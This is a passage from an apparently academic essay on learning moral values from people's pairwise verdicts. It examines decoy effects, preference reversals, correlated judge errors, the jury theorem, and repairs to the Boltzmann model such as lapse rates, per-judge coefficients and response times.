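A split of 84 to 16 means that moving the decoy multiplied the odds between A and B by about five, if it affected everyone's odds equally. Someone with no preference between A and B would pick A 70 percent of the time with one decoy and 30 percent with the other. A learner that assumes β is 2 would infer that A is better by 0.4 in the first case and worse by 0.4 in the second. Whoever writes the menu can therefore influence the values the learner infers.

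Two larger online experiments, with 475 and 456 people, used more varied dilemmas, such as which prisoner to release from a crowded jail and whether to pay more for boots from a company that treats its workers well. The results were less uniform. In the first, participants switched towards the option favoured by a one-respect decoy in 22 percent of pairs and away from it in 15 percent. With decoys that were worse in both respects, switches in the two directions were equally common. In the second, about 10 percent switched towards the favoured option and 5 percent away from it. Participants in that experiment saw both menus in a single session and repeated their earlier answers about 80 percent of the time, so they may have remembered them.

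Hao and Lewis think that some of the variation arises because people rank things differently. One menu included a man who robbed a child to buy medicine for his own sick child and, as the decoy, a man who did the same for a sick parent. Anyone who thinks the parent's need is more pressing will see the decoy as the better option. A simulation using the rankings of 57 students reproduced the pattern of reversals across scenarios fairly well. The attraction effect therefore seems to occur in ethical choices, but its size in one dilemma poorly predicts its size in another.

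Reversing may not be a mistake either. It is hard to compare a 40 percent chance of saving 25 people with a 30 percent chance of saving 33, but easy to see that A beats its decoy. Hao and Lewis favour a theory in which people get better results on average by combining noisy calculations with easy comparisons of this kind. In a parallel experiment, 150 students chose between gambles, and those who reversed more often also chose gambles with higher expected winnings. There was no such relationship for the rescue plans, possibly because nearly everyone did about as well as they could. If the theory is right, the third option is relevant because it helps people judge the other two.

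### Rankings that flip

A binary verdict has only two possible answers, so no decoy answer can be added. But a judge may see the act alone or next to another act, and the formula assumes that the act's value is the same either way. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, report six studies with 719 participants that contradict this assumption. They compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged the acts separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they judged them side by side.

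*Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023), an earlier presentation of the research, describes an experiment with 305 people and six pairs of dilemmas. The direct killing saved 100 people and the indirect killing saved 5. People who saw only one kind of act rated the indirect killing clearly higher, with an average of 1.32 against 0.13 for the direct killing, where higher numbers mean more right. People who saw both rated them almost equally, with averages of 0.59 for the direct killing and 0.50 for the indirect killing.

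Asking for a number produced a larger change. Some participants chose which of the two acts was more right, and others filled in a missing number of lives to make the acts equally right. Someone who says that the direct killing would need to save 40 people to match the indirect one implies that it is better when it saves 100. Participants favoured the direct killing in 60 percent of pairs when they chose and in 92 percent when they filled in the number. In another experiment, 134 students did both tasks about two weeks apart, and the figures were 53 and 86 percent.

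Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found the same pattern with less sensational material. Their participants judged which of two cancer programmes it was more ethical to fund, one that saved more patients or one that spared patients a painful symptom. In a group of 138 students who did the tasks at least 13 days apart, participants favoured the life-saving programme more often when they filled in a number than when they chose between the programmes or rated them. Across the nine pairs of programmes, an average of about 29 percent of answers reversed in that direction and 17 percent in the other. As with the decoys, noise alone would have made the two figures equal.

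The format of a question can change β, which affects how clearly a ranking shows up in the answers, but no positive β can reverse a ranking. To fit these results, the model would need different values for the same act in different formats. Landy and colleagues conclude that people sometimes construct moral judgments on the spot from whatever the task makes prominent. Brutality is vivid in any setting, but it is hard to say whether saving five people is a lot without another number to compare it with. People may instead have one settled ranking that some formats distort, but then the learner would need to know which formats those are.

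### Ten judges who agree

When a question pushes most people the same way, their errors coincide, which violates the assumption that errors are independent. The effect is clearest when judges agree.

Suppose again that a learner thinks one act is either better than another by 1 or worse by 1, starts with even odds, and assumes β is 2. If ten judges all say the first act is better and their errors are independent, the odds that it is better become exp(20), or about 485 million to one.

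Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all ten are repeating a single judgment, perhaps one they learned from the same teacher. That judgment is right with probability σ(2), or 0.8808. The probability that all ten favour the first act is then

If it is better: 0.9 × 0.8808^10 + 0.1 × 0.8808 = 0.341

If it is worse: 0.9 × 0.1192^10 + 0.1 × 0.1192 = 0.0119

The odds are now about 29 to one, down from 485 million to one. Ten independent mistakes would happen about six times in ten billion, so nearly all of the second probability comes from the possibility of copying. Reducing the chance of copying to 1 percent raises the odds only to about 240 to one. The learner's confidence depends almost entirely on how likely it thinks a shared mistake is, and the standard model sets that probability to zero.

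Adding more judges makes things worse:

| Judges, all in agreement | Odds if errors are independent | Odds with a 10 percent chance that all repeat one judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 403 | 52 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 47 |
| 10 | 485 million | 29 |
| 20 | 235 quadrillion | 13 |

Judges with this β make a mistake about one time in eight when the gap is 1, so twenty of them working independently would all give the right answer only 8 percent of the time. When twenty agree, copying becomes the more likely explanation, and copied verdicts count as a single verdict. This inference depends on the learner being sure that the gap is no larger than 1. A learner that allows for larger gaps could instead take unanimity as a sign that the case is obvious. The learner can't tell from agreement alone whether the gap is large or the judges have a common source.

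### Where shared errors come from

Copying between judges is an extreme case of dependent errors. Judges who have never met can also share errors because something else influenced them all. The remedy depends on whether that influence comes from the case, the occasion or the judges.

Errors specific to a case usually come from its description. If the summary of a kidney case leaves out that one patient has already refused a transplant, everyone who reads it will make the same mistake. Recruiting more judges or asking the same ones again will not help, because they will all read the same summary. The learner needs a different description of the case. Wording that pushes people towards one answer causes the same problem and needs the same remedy.

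Occasion-specific errors come from things like tiredness, the order of the questions or that morning's news. They affect all the verdicts from one sitting, so ten cases judged in one afternoon provide less evidence than ten judged on different days. Asking again on another day helps with these errors, as long as the judge's standard has not drifted in the meantime. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports that people became less inconsistent about morally equivalent cases when they could judge them again.

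A judge's systematic errors come from upbringing, principles learned early, or what the judge stands to gain, and they recur whenever the judge considers a case of the relevant kind. If one person is asked twenty times which of two patients should get a kidney and always gives the same answer, we learn very precisely what that person thinks, but the later answers add little evidence about who should get it. Asking other people helps if they grew up with different influences, but much less if they all come from the same village.

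If V is the community's standard, an upbringing that everyone shares can't make them all wrong, because its influence is part of the standard the learner is trying to infer. If V is each judge's own view, disagreement may only mean that judges have different values. Shared errors are the biggest problem for a learner that takes V to be the moral truth, since it benefits most from combining many people's verdicts.

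### What the jury theorem requires

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a precise version of the hope that many judges together will get close to the truth. He considered people voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). If each voter is right more than half the time, with the same probability, and their errors are independent, then larger groups are more likely to reach the right majority decision, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. For example, if independent judges are each right 88 percent of the time, the majority is right 96 percent of the time in a group of three and 99 percent in a group of five.

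A learner that uses the Boltzmann formula relies on the same reasoning. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that the majority is right as

1 / (1 + (q/p)^d)

where p and q are each voter's chances of being right and wrong, and d is the number of votes by which the majority won. In the Boltzmann model, q/p is exp(−βΔ), so this is σ(dβΔ). Only the margin matters, which means that a vote of 505 to 495 deserves exactly as much confidence as a vote of 10 to 0. With β = 2 and a gap of 1, that is 485 million to one in both cases. But a thousand such judges should have split about 880 to 120, so the near tie is strong evidence that the assumptions are wrong. A learner that holds them fixed will never notice.

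Competent judges' verdicts are bound to be correlated because the judges respond to the same facts. Condorcet's theorem therefore usually requires only that verdicts be independent given the correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions*, argue that even this is too much to expect. Their example is a trial where sunny weather puts every juror in a forgiving mood. Even if we know that the defendant is innocent and that the jurors don't influence each other, learning that one juror voted to acquit makes it more likely that the sun was shining, and therefore that the next juror will acquit too.

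Dietrich and Spiekermann propose treating all the circumstances that jurors share, including the weather, the evidence and the correct answer, as part of the problem they face. Once the problem is fixed, jurors who don't influence one another make independent errors, apart from some unusual cases. But some circumstances mislead almost everyone. If all the witnesses lie, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, and adding jurors makes a wrong majority more likely. In a simple version of the model, each juror is right with probability p on easy problems and 1 − p on hard ones. As the jury grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the proportion of problems that are easy.

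For example, if 80 percent of cases are easy and p is 0.88, an individual is right about 73 percent of the time. A very large panel is right 80 percent of the time, because adding members removes random errors but not shared ones.

The Boltzmann model rules out moral questions that most judges get wrong. If β is positive, σ(βΔ) is above one half for every case with any moral difference, so the model implies that most judges will be right about every such case if there are enough of them. But where most people brought up in a slave-owning society thought slavery was acceptable, asking more of them would have made the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

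Dietrich and Spiekermann offer a reason to think that easy problems are more common. Someone who was usually wrong about yes-or-no questions would eventually notice and could start giving the opposite answer. This argument works well for weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained, but it is much weaker for moral verdicts, because no comparable event shows a judge that a verdict was wrong.

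The theorem can still hold when errors are somewhat correlated. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes Ladha's 1992 proof that a majority can do better than the average voter if voters are competent enough and not too dependent on one another. It also describes Kaniovski's 2010 result that groups with the same pairwise correlations can have majorities of very different accuracy. The ten judges show how large such differences can be. In the example with a 10 percent chance of copying, the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.1. If one judge is instead an opinion leader, and each of the other nine separately has a 32 percent chance of copying the leader, every pair's errors are at least as correlated as before. But unanimity now gives odds of about 13,000 to one instead of 29 to one, because it is much less likely that all nine copied. *Bridging Dependence* (2026)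 works out how models with an opinion leader relate to standard measures of correlation, but a learner also needs information about which kind of dependence it faces.

### Judges with their own consistent mistakes

Zhang and Conitzer (2019), in *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents' Judgments*, instead assume that each judge's errors are connected. In their model, there is one correct rule for deciding cases, and each judge has an imperfect copy of it. The copies are drawn independently across judges, but each judge applies their own copy without error. Someone who wrongly believes that age should count against a patient will therefore make that mistake in every case where it matters, and will look consistent. In the Boltzmann model, by contrast, a judge's errors are independent from one verdict to the next.

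Zhang and Conitzer compare the judges to examiners who each use their own flawed answer key to decide whether a completed true-or-false exam should pass. The learner sees only the passes and fails, and has to work out the correct key. The number of judges needed grows only logarithmically with the number of questions, but quickly as the judges get worse. It takes roughly four times as many judges if they have each answer right 62.5 percent of the time instead of 75 percent.

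Collecting more verdicts from each judge cannot make up for having too few judges. Even with every judge's complete answer key, the learner would still need about the same number of judges to find the correct key. Many judges who give one verdict each can be enough, although the learner then needs more verdicts in total than there are questions. So a project that can afford a thousand verdicts should be wary of getting them all from five people. A Boltzmann model that pools everyone's answers with a single β treats a thousand verdicts from five people the same as a thousand verdicts from many people.

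The framework assumes that the judges' copies of the correct rule are independent, and that on average a copy is closer to that rule than to any other. If a common upbringing gives all the judges the same wrong answer to a question, the learner will adopt it. Zhang and Conitzer leave open whether there is a correct moral rule and say that it can be treated as a useful fiction. But if the fictional rule is just whatever most judges' copies have in common, most judges cannot get it wrong.

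### Measuring the correlation

The correlation between errors is easy to measure when the right answers are known. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. For each of 1,000 items, Kohli took the most common answer among 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey research converts this into a number of independent votes:

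effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

The nine models are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models can't raise this number above about 2.6. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been correct about 94 percent of the time, but it was correct only 72 percent of the time, no better than the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, while independence predicted 0.02 percent. Choosing models from different developers barely helped, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

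These were questions about language, so the figures don't carry over to moral verdicts from people or models. Neither does the method, because it requires knowing which verdicts are errors, and agreement between judges doesn't show that. Suppose two judges give the same verdict in 90.5 percent of cases. They may each be right 95 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, since 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. But the same verdicts could also come from judges who are each right only 60 percent of the time, with both right in 55.25 percent of cases and both wrong in 35.25 percent.

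Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. If everyone's verdicts vary around a common impression, as Beckstead's second compass varies around one reading of the first, enough verdicts will reveal the impression but not how often it is wrong. Some statistical methods estimate each judge's error rate without knowing the answers, but they assume that errors are independent, so they treat shared mistakes as correct answers. When Kohli tried the best-known of these, the Dawid-Skene method, on the nine models, it was right slightly less often than a simple majority vote.

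Researchers can still detect some shared errors in moral verdicts from contradictions. If a person approves of an act under one description and condemns it under an equivalent one, at least one verdict must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. If most of the people who contradict themselves do so in the same direction, the description is causing a shared error. Lemli and Landy's reversals, 29 percent in one direction and 17 percent in the other, are evidence of such an error. Contradictions give only a minimum estimate of shared error, because a mistake that people make under every description produces none.

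A fuller study would have the same judges assess the same cases on several days and in several versions, assigned at random. Comparing versions would then show how much of the error comes from the description, and comparing days would show how much comes from the occasion. The study would also need to allow mistaken approvals and mistaken condemnations to be correlated across judges to different degrees. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which uses votes from 28 language models on four tasks, lets the correlation differ between cases that deserve approval and cases that don't. A model of moral judges might need to do the same if, for instance, they share a habit of excusing certain wrongs but each condemn harmless acts for different reasons.

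Upbringing is harder to study, since nobody can assign it at random. The best available comparison is between judges from different societies. If two societies reach opposite verdicts about the same act in the same circumstances, and there is a moral truth about it, most people in one of them share an error. Agreement between societies is better evidence for a verdict than agreement within either one, but two societies can still make the same mistake, as many did about slavery.

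## Likelihoods that allow for the errors people make

A wrong model of a judge's mistakes does harm only if it distorts the values a learner infers. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured this distortion with simulated people, because nobody can make a real person commit just one kind of mistake or look up what that person truly values. Each simulated person moved around a small world of ten locations, three of which gave rewards. Some of these people were short-sighted, and others were too optimistic or too sure of their control over events. The learner watched up to thirty steps and estimated the size of the rewards.

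A learner that knew which kind of mistake a person was making did well, often better than with a perfectly rational person. This can happen because a short-sighted person changes course when a nearby reward becomes attractive, while a perfect planner may take the same route whatever the rewards are worth. Assuming Boltzmann noise for everyone reduced accuracy far more than the mistakes themselves did, and the learner sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. For example, when a short-sighted person takes a small reward close by because they can't see a larger one further off, the learner concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the larger one.

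The simulated people were planning journeys, so the size of the loss doesn't carry over to verdicts, but the mechanism does. A judge who considers only a policy's immediate effects may approve of one that does great harm later, and a Boltzmann learner will infer that the judge doesn't mind the later harm. Chan and colleagues also found that a learner that assumed the right kind of mistake but the wrong degree of it often did better than the Boltzmann learner, which is a good reason to expect even crude corrections to help.

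Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a learner can infer very wrong values from someone who differs only slightly from the assumed model, but the proof requires those differences to fall exactly on the actions that the learner happens to see. They also proved that, under milder assumptions, the expected squared error in the inferred values is at most 2/c times the average divergence between real and assumed behaviour, where c measures how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak.

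When a learner estimates one gap with the Boltzmann formula, this sharpness is β² × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the better answer. With β at 2, it is 0.42 at a gap of 1 but 0.0013 at a gap of 4. If the gap might be as large as 4, the guarantee is about three hundred times weaker than if the gap is at most 1, because the sharpness is lowest in the clearest moral cases.

A learner can use a wrong model of the judge and still rank courses of action correctly. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a model robust to an error if unlimited data would still lead the learner to values equivalent to the true ones, for instance values that rank courses of action in the same order. A learner that assumes β is 1 when it is 2 meets this standard, because the values it learns are the true ones doubled. A learner that ignores a pull toward inaction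 does not meet it, as in the example of the judge who was reluctant to start a vaccination programme.

### Right verdicts, wrong ranking

Xing (2026) adds in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that a learner can get the ranking wrong even if most people get each comparison right. The paper's example has three items, which could be patients A, B and C, who need a kidney and whose claims are worth 2, 1 and 0. The reasons to favour A lie deep in the medical notes, while B's advantage over C is obvious. Suppose 60 percent of judges therefore prefer A to B, 60 percent A to C, and 88 percent B to C.

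If the data contain each comparison equally often and the learner fits a single β, it gives A a value of about 0.99, B 1.11 and C 0, so B gets the kidney. B wins more comparisons overall because it beats C so heavily. Collecting more verdicts only increases the learner's statistical confidence in this ranking. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. The Boltzmann formula with a fixed β treats both as small gaps in value.

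The ranking also depends on which pairs the researcher asks people to compare. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if people don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, training converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to their choices, weighting each pair by how often it appears. If nobody had compared B with C, A would have come first.

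Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2 percent of the pattern unexplained, compared with about 2.5 percent expected from chance. This rules out a single scale for those votes, though assuming one lost little accuracy. The votes mix many voters and topics, so uneven attention isn't the only possible cause.

### A lapse rate

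The simplest repair is to assume that judges sometimes answer at random. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained software to play video games and control simulated robots using people's choices between pairs of very short clips. They assumed that 10 percent of the answers were random, because people make some errors at a constant rate, however large the difference. With a lapse rate λ, the formula becomes

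P(A) = (1 − λ) × σ(βΔ) + λ/2

Random answers split evenly between the two options, so with λ at 0.1 the chance of a mistaken verdict never falls below 5 percent. This limits how much a single surprising verdict can count. The table gives the log-likelihood penalty for a verdict that goes against a gap when β is 1.

| Gap | Plain model | With a 10 percent lapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
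| 2 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

Suppose a learner is considering whether saving a drowning child is 8 units better or 8 units worse than keeping one's shoes dry. Evidence from related cases favours the child with log-odds of 5, or about 148 to 1. Then someone answers that the shoes matter more. In the plain model, this verdict multiplies the odds against saving the child by exp(8), or about 2,981, so the learner now favours the shoes by about 20 to 1. With the lapse rate, the same verdict multiplies those odds by only 19. The learner still favours the child by about 8 to 1, though a second such verdict from an unrelated person would make the learner favour the shoes.

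The result depends heavily on λ. Boerstler and colleagues' participants chose the patient with the obviously stronger claim 99.7 percent of the time, which implies a lapse rate λ of at most 0.6 percent. At that rate, one verdict for the shoes would multiply the odds by about 300 and overturn the learner's estimate after all. To measure λ, researchers need to include questions whose answers are beyond doubt and count the mistakes.

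A lapse rate also discards information about large gaps. If 99 of a hundred verdicts favour one option, the plain model estimates βΔ at 4.6. A model with λ fixed at 10 percent predicts about five dissents however large the gap is, so the single dissent puts no upper limit on its estimate. Because the penalty for a dissenting verdict levels off as the gap grows, the likelihood no longer has the shape that Hong and colleagues' guarantee requires.

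### A bias term

A lapse rate treats careless answers as evenly split between the two options, so it can't correct a bias toward one of them. The constant b can correct that bias, provided the researcher also asks each question in reverse, as in the vaccination example.

A judge may also favour certain people. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, describe an earlier model that gives each judge a bias for or against particular groups of items. In the kidney cases, such a bias could represent a judge who adds half a unit to the claim of any patient from their own country. The learner then needs data on which patients share the judge's nationality, and someone must decide that nationality is morally irrelevant before the preference can be called a bias.

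In another model that Shejole and colleagues describe, the judge sometimes compares the options' values and otherwise responds only to irrelevant features, such as an option's position on the screen. Under this model, position can decide some answers even in clear cases, whereas an added constant matters less as the gap between the values grows. Repeating a few clear cases with the options swapped would help to tell the two models apart.

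### A coefficient for each case

Xing's example needs a β that varies between comparisons, high for the obvious difference between B and C and low for the hidden advantages of A. Horter and colleagues take this approach to cognitive biases in human feedback. They ask a language model how likely it is that a person's answer reflects a bias, and convert that probability, D, into a coefficient:

β = σ(k × (θ − D))

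Here θ is the probability at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around θ. If k is 10 and θ is 0.5, β is 0.95 for an answer with a 20 percent chance of being biased and 0.05 for one with an 80 percent chance.

They tested this on questions with known answers, such as whether someone is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. In the training data, the biased answer won three out of four comparisons. After training with the adjusted β, a language model answered correctly 67.6 percent of the time on the larger dataset, up from 42.4 percent before training. With a fixed β, the figure was about 1.7 percent whatever the value of β, as expected, since a uniform change in β only rescales the learned values.

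The improvement depended on the language model identifying the bias. Compared with the fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for types of bias that the model identified more than 85 percent of the time, and by at most one point for types that it identified less than 55 percent of the time.

Because this β depends on the answer as well as the question, it acts more as a rule for weighting evidence than as a model of how people choose. Suppose judges split evenly between two options, and the detector assigns a β of 0.95 to verdicts for the first and 0.05 to verdicts for the second. The best-fitting gap is then about 3.7 in favour of the first option, and almost all of it comes from the detector.

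This is reasonable when a theorem of probability settles who is right. In ethics, whoever defines the biases decides much of what the learner will value. A detector that treats refusing to kill one to save five as omission bias would give little weight to a principle that many people hold on reflection. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret people's answers only where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. Moral philosophy has no comparable set of agreed mistakes to rely on.

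We can't estimate a separate β for each case from the verdicts alone. Xing proves that if β and the bias can both differ for every comparison, any assignment of values can fit any set of verdicts. A low β also requires more verdicts, because the number needed grows with 1/β². Telling a gap of 1 from a gap of −1 with at most a 5 percent chance of error takes at least 81 independent verdicts if β is 0.2, and at least 324 if β is 0.1.

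### A coefficient for each judge

People differ in how reliably they detect the same difference. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people repeatedly judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The fitted slopes, which play the role of β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. If judges of moral cases differ this much, a learner that uses one β for everybody gives too much weight to the verdicts of the least discerning judges.

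Shejole and colleagues estimate a separate β for each judge together with the values of the options, without needing questions with known answers. Their procedure starts with provisional values, estimates how closely each judge's choices follow them, re-estimates the values with more weight on the judges whose choices follow them closely, and repeats. This requires several verdicts from each person and enough shared cases to compare people. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) shows that asking everyone about the same pair puts their βs on a common scale.

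An estimate of β from only a few verdicts is unreliable, since even an error-prone judge may give five consistent answers by chance. A hierarchical model treats each judge's β as a draw from a group and pulls uncertain estimates toward the group's average. Suppose the average is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between judges, and the estimate from one judge's verdicts alone is 3. If the standard error of that estimate is 1, the combined estimate is about 1.4. If more verdicts reduce the standard error to 0.25 and the judge's own estimate stays at 3, the combined estimate is 2.6.

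The same method can separate how strict raters are from how well they tell cases apart. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a dataset of clinicians' judgments on mental healthcare, gives each clinician an offset and a slope, since some experts apply stricter criteria than others. *PEBS* (2026) similarly shrinks each rater's adjustments toward the group's, and warns that pooling everyone's ratings produces a model of an average rater who may not resemble any real one.

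### Response times

The other repairs have trouble with large gaps, because a judge who always gives the same answer reveals only a ranking. Response times can help. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up to a boundary as it does in Cohen and Quinlan's model. If the learner ignores the times, this model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. With the boundaries at 1 and −1, it predicts

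P(A) = σ(2Δ) and average time = tanh(Δ)/Δ

where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. At a gap of 3, the person picks the better option 99.8 percent of the time and takes 0.33 units of time on average. At a gap of 8, they almost never make a mistake and take 0.125 units. The verdicts are practically identical, but the larger gap produces answers more than twice as fast. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when values depend linearly on an option's features, the error of an estimate from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of those values, and that using the times avoids this.

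The experiment with tilted bars supports the basic idea. Average response time was 2.2 seconds when the bars were tied and 1.4 seconds when the difference between them was largest.

Response times also depend on reading speed and the length of the case. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within groups, such as one person's answers, and uses only their order. With simulated response times, this method needed 61 to 83 percent as much data as the Bradley-Terry model to reach the same accuracy. The gain could be smaller for real moral verdicts.

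Quick answers are a problem for a learner that combines this repair with a lapse rate. The drift-diffusion model treats a very quick verdict as a sign of a large gap, but someone who answers a long case in two seconds probably hasn't read it. Recording how long each person spends reading the case before answering would help to separate confident answers from careless ones.

### The lone dissenter

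Suppose the learner is in a slave-owning society, and the evidence it has collected favours slavery by the same 148 to 1. One person then says firmly that slavery is wrong. The plain model switches to that view, while the model with a 10 percent lapse rate stays about 89 percent confident that slavery is right. The lapse rate reduces the influence of this correct answer, just as it did for the careless answer about the drowning child.

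The plain model is no better, because the next slaveholder's verdict would multiply the odds by 2,981 in the other direction and cancel the abolitionist's. A learner that any single answer can overturn is also easy to manipulate, and most surprising answers to clear questions are probably slips or misreadings. It therefore makes sense to discount surprising answers somewhat, but the usual methods treat a principled dissenter much like an inattentive respondent.

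Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, give each judge a separate lapse rate and weight each verdict by the probability that it was informed. If a judge with a lapse rate of 10 percent favours an option rated 8 units lower than the alternative, that verdict gets a weight of 0.006. The dissent also lowers the judge's estimated reliability. Someone who dissents on five of twenty seemingly clear cases ends up with a lapse rate of about 50 percent, leaving aside the prior, and their next dissent multiplies the odds in favour of their view by only 3, instead of 19 at a lapse rate of 10 percent. An abolitionist who also objects to flogging, child labour and the subjection of women therefore loses influence with every objection.

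Shejole and colleagues' model allows β to be negative for judges who tend to choose the worse option, which helps the learner handle people who sabotage a survey. But a reformer who regularly contradicts the majority would also get a negative β, and the learner would count their condemnation of slavery as evidence in favour of slavery. The model fits the verdicts equally well if every value and every β changes sign, in which case the reformer is reliable and the majority tends to choose the worse option. Only the assumption that most judges are competent favours the reading in which the reformer is wrong.

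Asking the dissenter again helps show whether the first verdict was a slip. With a 10 percent lapse rate, a judge would slip twice independently on the same clear case about once in four hundred times, so a repeated verdict is strong evidence that the judge means it. If V is the judge's own view, the learner should then give that judge different values instead of a lower β. If V is the moral truth, repetition doesn't show that the verdict is right, because a person can firmly hold a wrong view, as the slaveholders did.

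Researchers can keep the lapse rate and still take the dissenter seriously. They could use the weights that Aczel and colleagues compute to find the verdicts that fit worst, then ask those judges for their reasons. A judge who misread the question will usually say so, while an abolitionist will have an argument that other judges can consider.

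## What the data can reveal about a judge's rationality coefficient

Several of the repairs to the formula give each judge or each case its own β. Verdicts alone can't show how large that β is, because the formula uses β only multiplied by the value gap. Suppose one judge has a β of 1 and thinks one patient's claim to a kidney is stronger by 2, while a steadier judge has a β of 2 and thinks it is stronger by 1. Both choose that patient with probability σ(2), about 88 percent, so their verdicts will not tell them apart however many times they are asked.

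### What a set of verdicts fixes

This ambiguity arises whenever we infer motives from behaviour without knowing how reliable the person is. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), a paper on inferring what players of a game want from how they play, gives the example of a highly rational player with little at stake who behaves just like a highly irrational player with a lot at stake.

Xing shows why more verdicts of the same kind don't help. Fisher information measures how much we learn about an unknown quantity from an answer. If p is the probability of the verdict and Δ is the gap, the Fisher information is β² × p × (1 − p) for the gap, which is the sharpness in Hong and colleagues' guarantee, and Δ² × p × (1 − p) for β. Each formula assumes we already know the other quantity. If we know neither, a slightly larger β and a slightly smaller gap can give the same p, so no number of verdicts can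 separate the two.

A judge's verdicts can reveal how large the difference in value between one pair of options is relative to another. If the judge favours one option 88 percent of the time in one pair and 73 percent of the time in another, the log-odds are about 2 and 1, so the first difference is about twice the second whatever β is. Verdicts on many patients can likewise show that a year of extra life counts for as much as three years of waiting. A system that only has to rank patients by one person's values doesn't need to know β.

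A system needs to know β to combine several people's values. Suppose three judges disagree about whether a kidney should go to a parent or a retired nurse. One favours the parent 88 percent of the time, which implies that β times the difference in value is 2. The other two favour the nurse 69 percent of the time, which implies a product of 0.8 each. A system that sets every β to 1 and adds up the values will choose the parent, by 2 to 1.6. But if the first judge's β is 2 and the others' is 0.8, the difference in value is 1 for all three judges, so the nurse should win by 2 to 1, and the system has mistaken the first judge's consistency for a stronger preference.

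Fixing the unit by convention gives a definite β. Shejole and colleagues rescale the options' values so that their root mean square is 1. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on adapting AI models to individual users, requires the feature weights to be nonnegative and add up to 1. Suppose a judge's fitted products of β and each weight are 1.2 for years of life gained, 0.6 for waiting time and 0.2 for dependents. Under this rule, β is their sum, 2, and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A judge whose products are half as large has the same weights and a β of 1.

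This is a sound way to remove the mathematical ambiguity, but it assumes that everyone cares the same total amount about the listed features. A judge who thinks most patients' claims are nearly equal, and so answers almost evenly, gets a low β and is classed as noisy, even though the judge may be accurately reporting a considered view.

### The same problem in economics

Economists who model consumer choice call this the problem of scale. In *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, Hess and Train (2017) write a person's utility from an option as a weighted sum of its features plus a random disturbance. Since utility has no units, halving the disturbance has the same effect on choices as doubling every weight. A person whose choices are less random therefore appears to care more about every feature.

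People may differ a good deal in how randomly they choose, and a careful model might be able to measure this separately from their tastes. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010) cites researchers who argue that much of the apparent variation in taste is variation in randomness. It builds a model that allows for both and compares it with simpler ones on ten data sets.

Hess and Train object that no such model can separate differences in randomness from other causes of correlation between the weights. In their example, some customers choosing household appliances respond strongly to both rebates and cheap financing, which makes the two weights rise and fall together. Others dislike borrowing and so prefer rebates, which makes one weight rise as the other falls. Differences in randomness would also make the weights rise and fall together. If a researcher finds a correlation of 0.3,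 it is the combined result of all three, and the data don't show how much each contributed. A model with a single scale parameter attributes the whole correlation to that parameter.

Judges who give a lot of weight to years of life gained may also give a lot of weight to dependents, because both matter to someone who cares mainly about welfare. In a model where judges differ only in their rationality coefficient β, these judges will look unusually reliable. With five features there are ten correlations between pairs of weights, and such a model has only one number to account for them all.

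A researcher can sometimes show that two judges differ in more than β. If one judge's weights on two features are 2 and 1 and another's are 1 and 2, no single multiplier turns one set into the other, so the judges must have different values. Finding that a single multiplier does fit is much weaker evidence that they differ only in β. Hess and Train say that when a scale-only model fits the data as well as a more general one, a researcher may conclude only that the pattern is the one scale differences would produce. The data may also be too few to reveal other causes. Even with enough data, a judge with stronger convictions about everything would produce exactly the same pattern as one with a higher β.

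### Turning every value upside down

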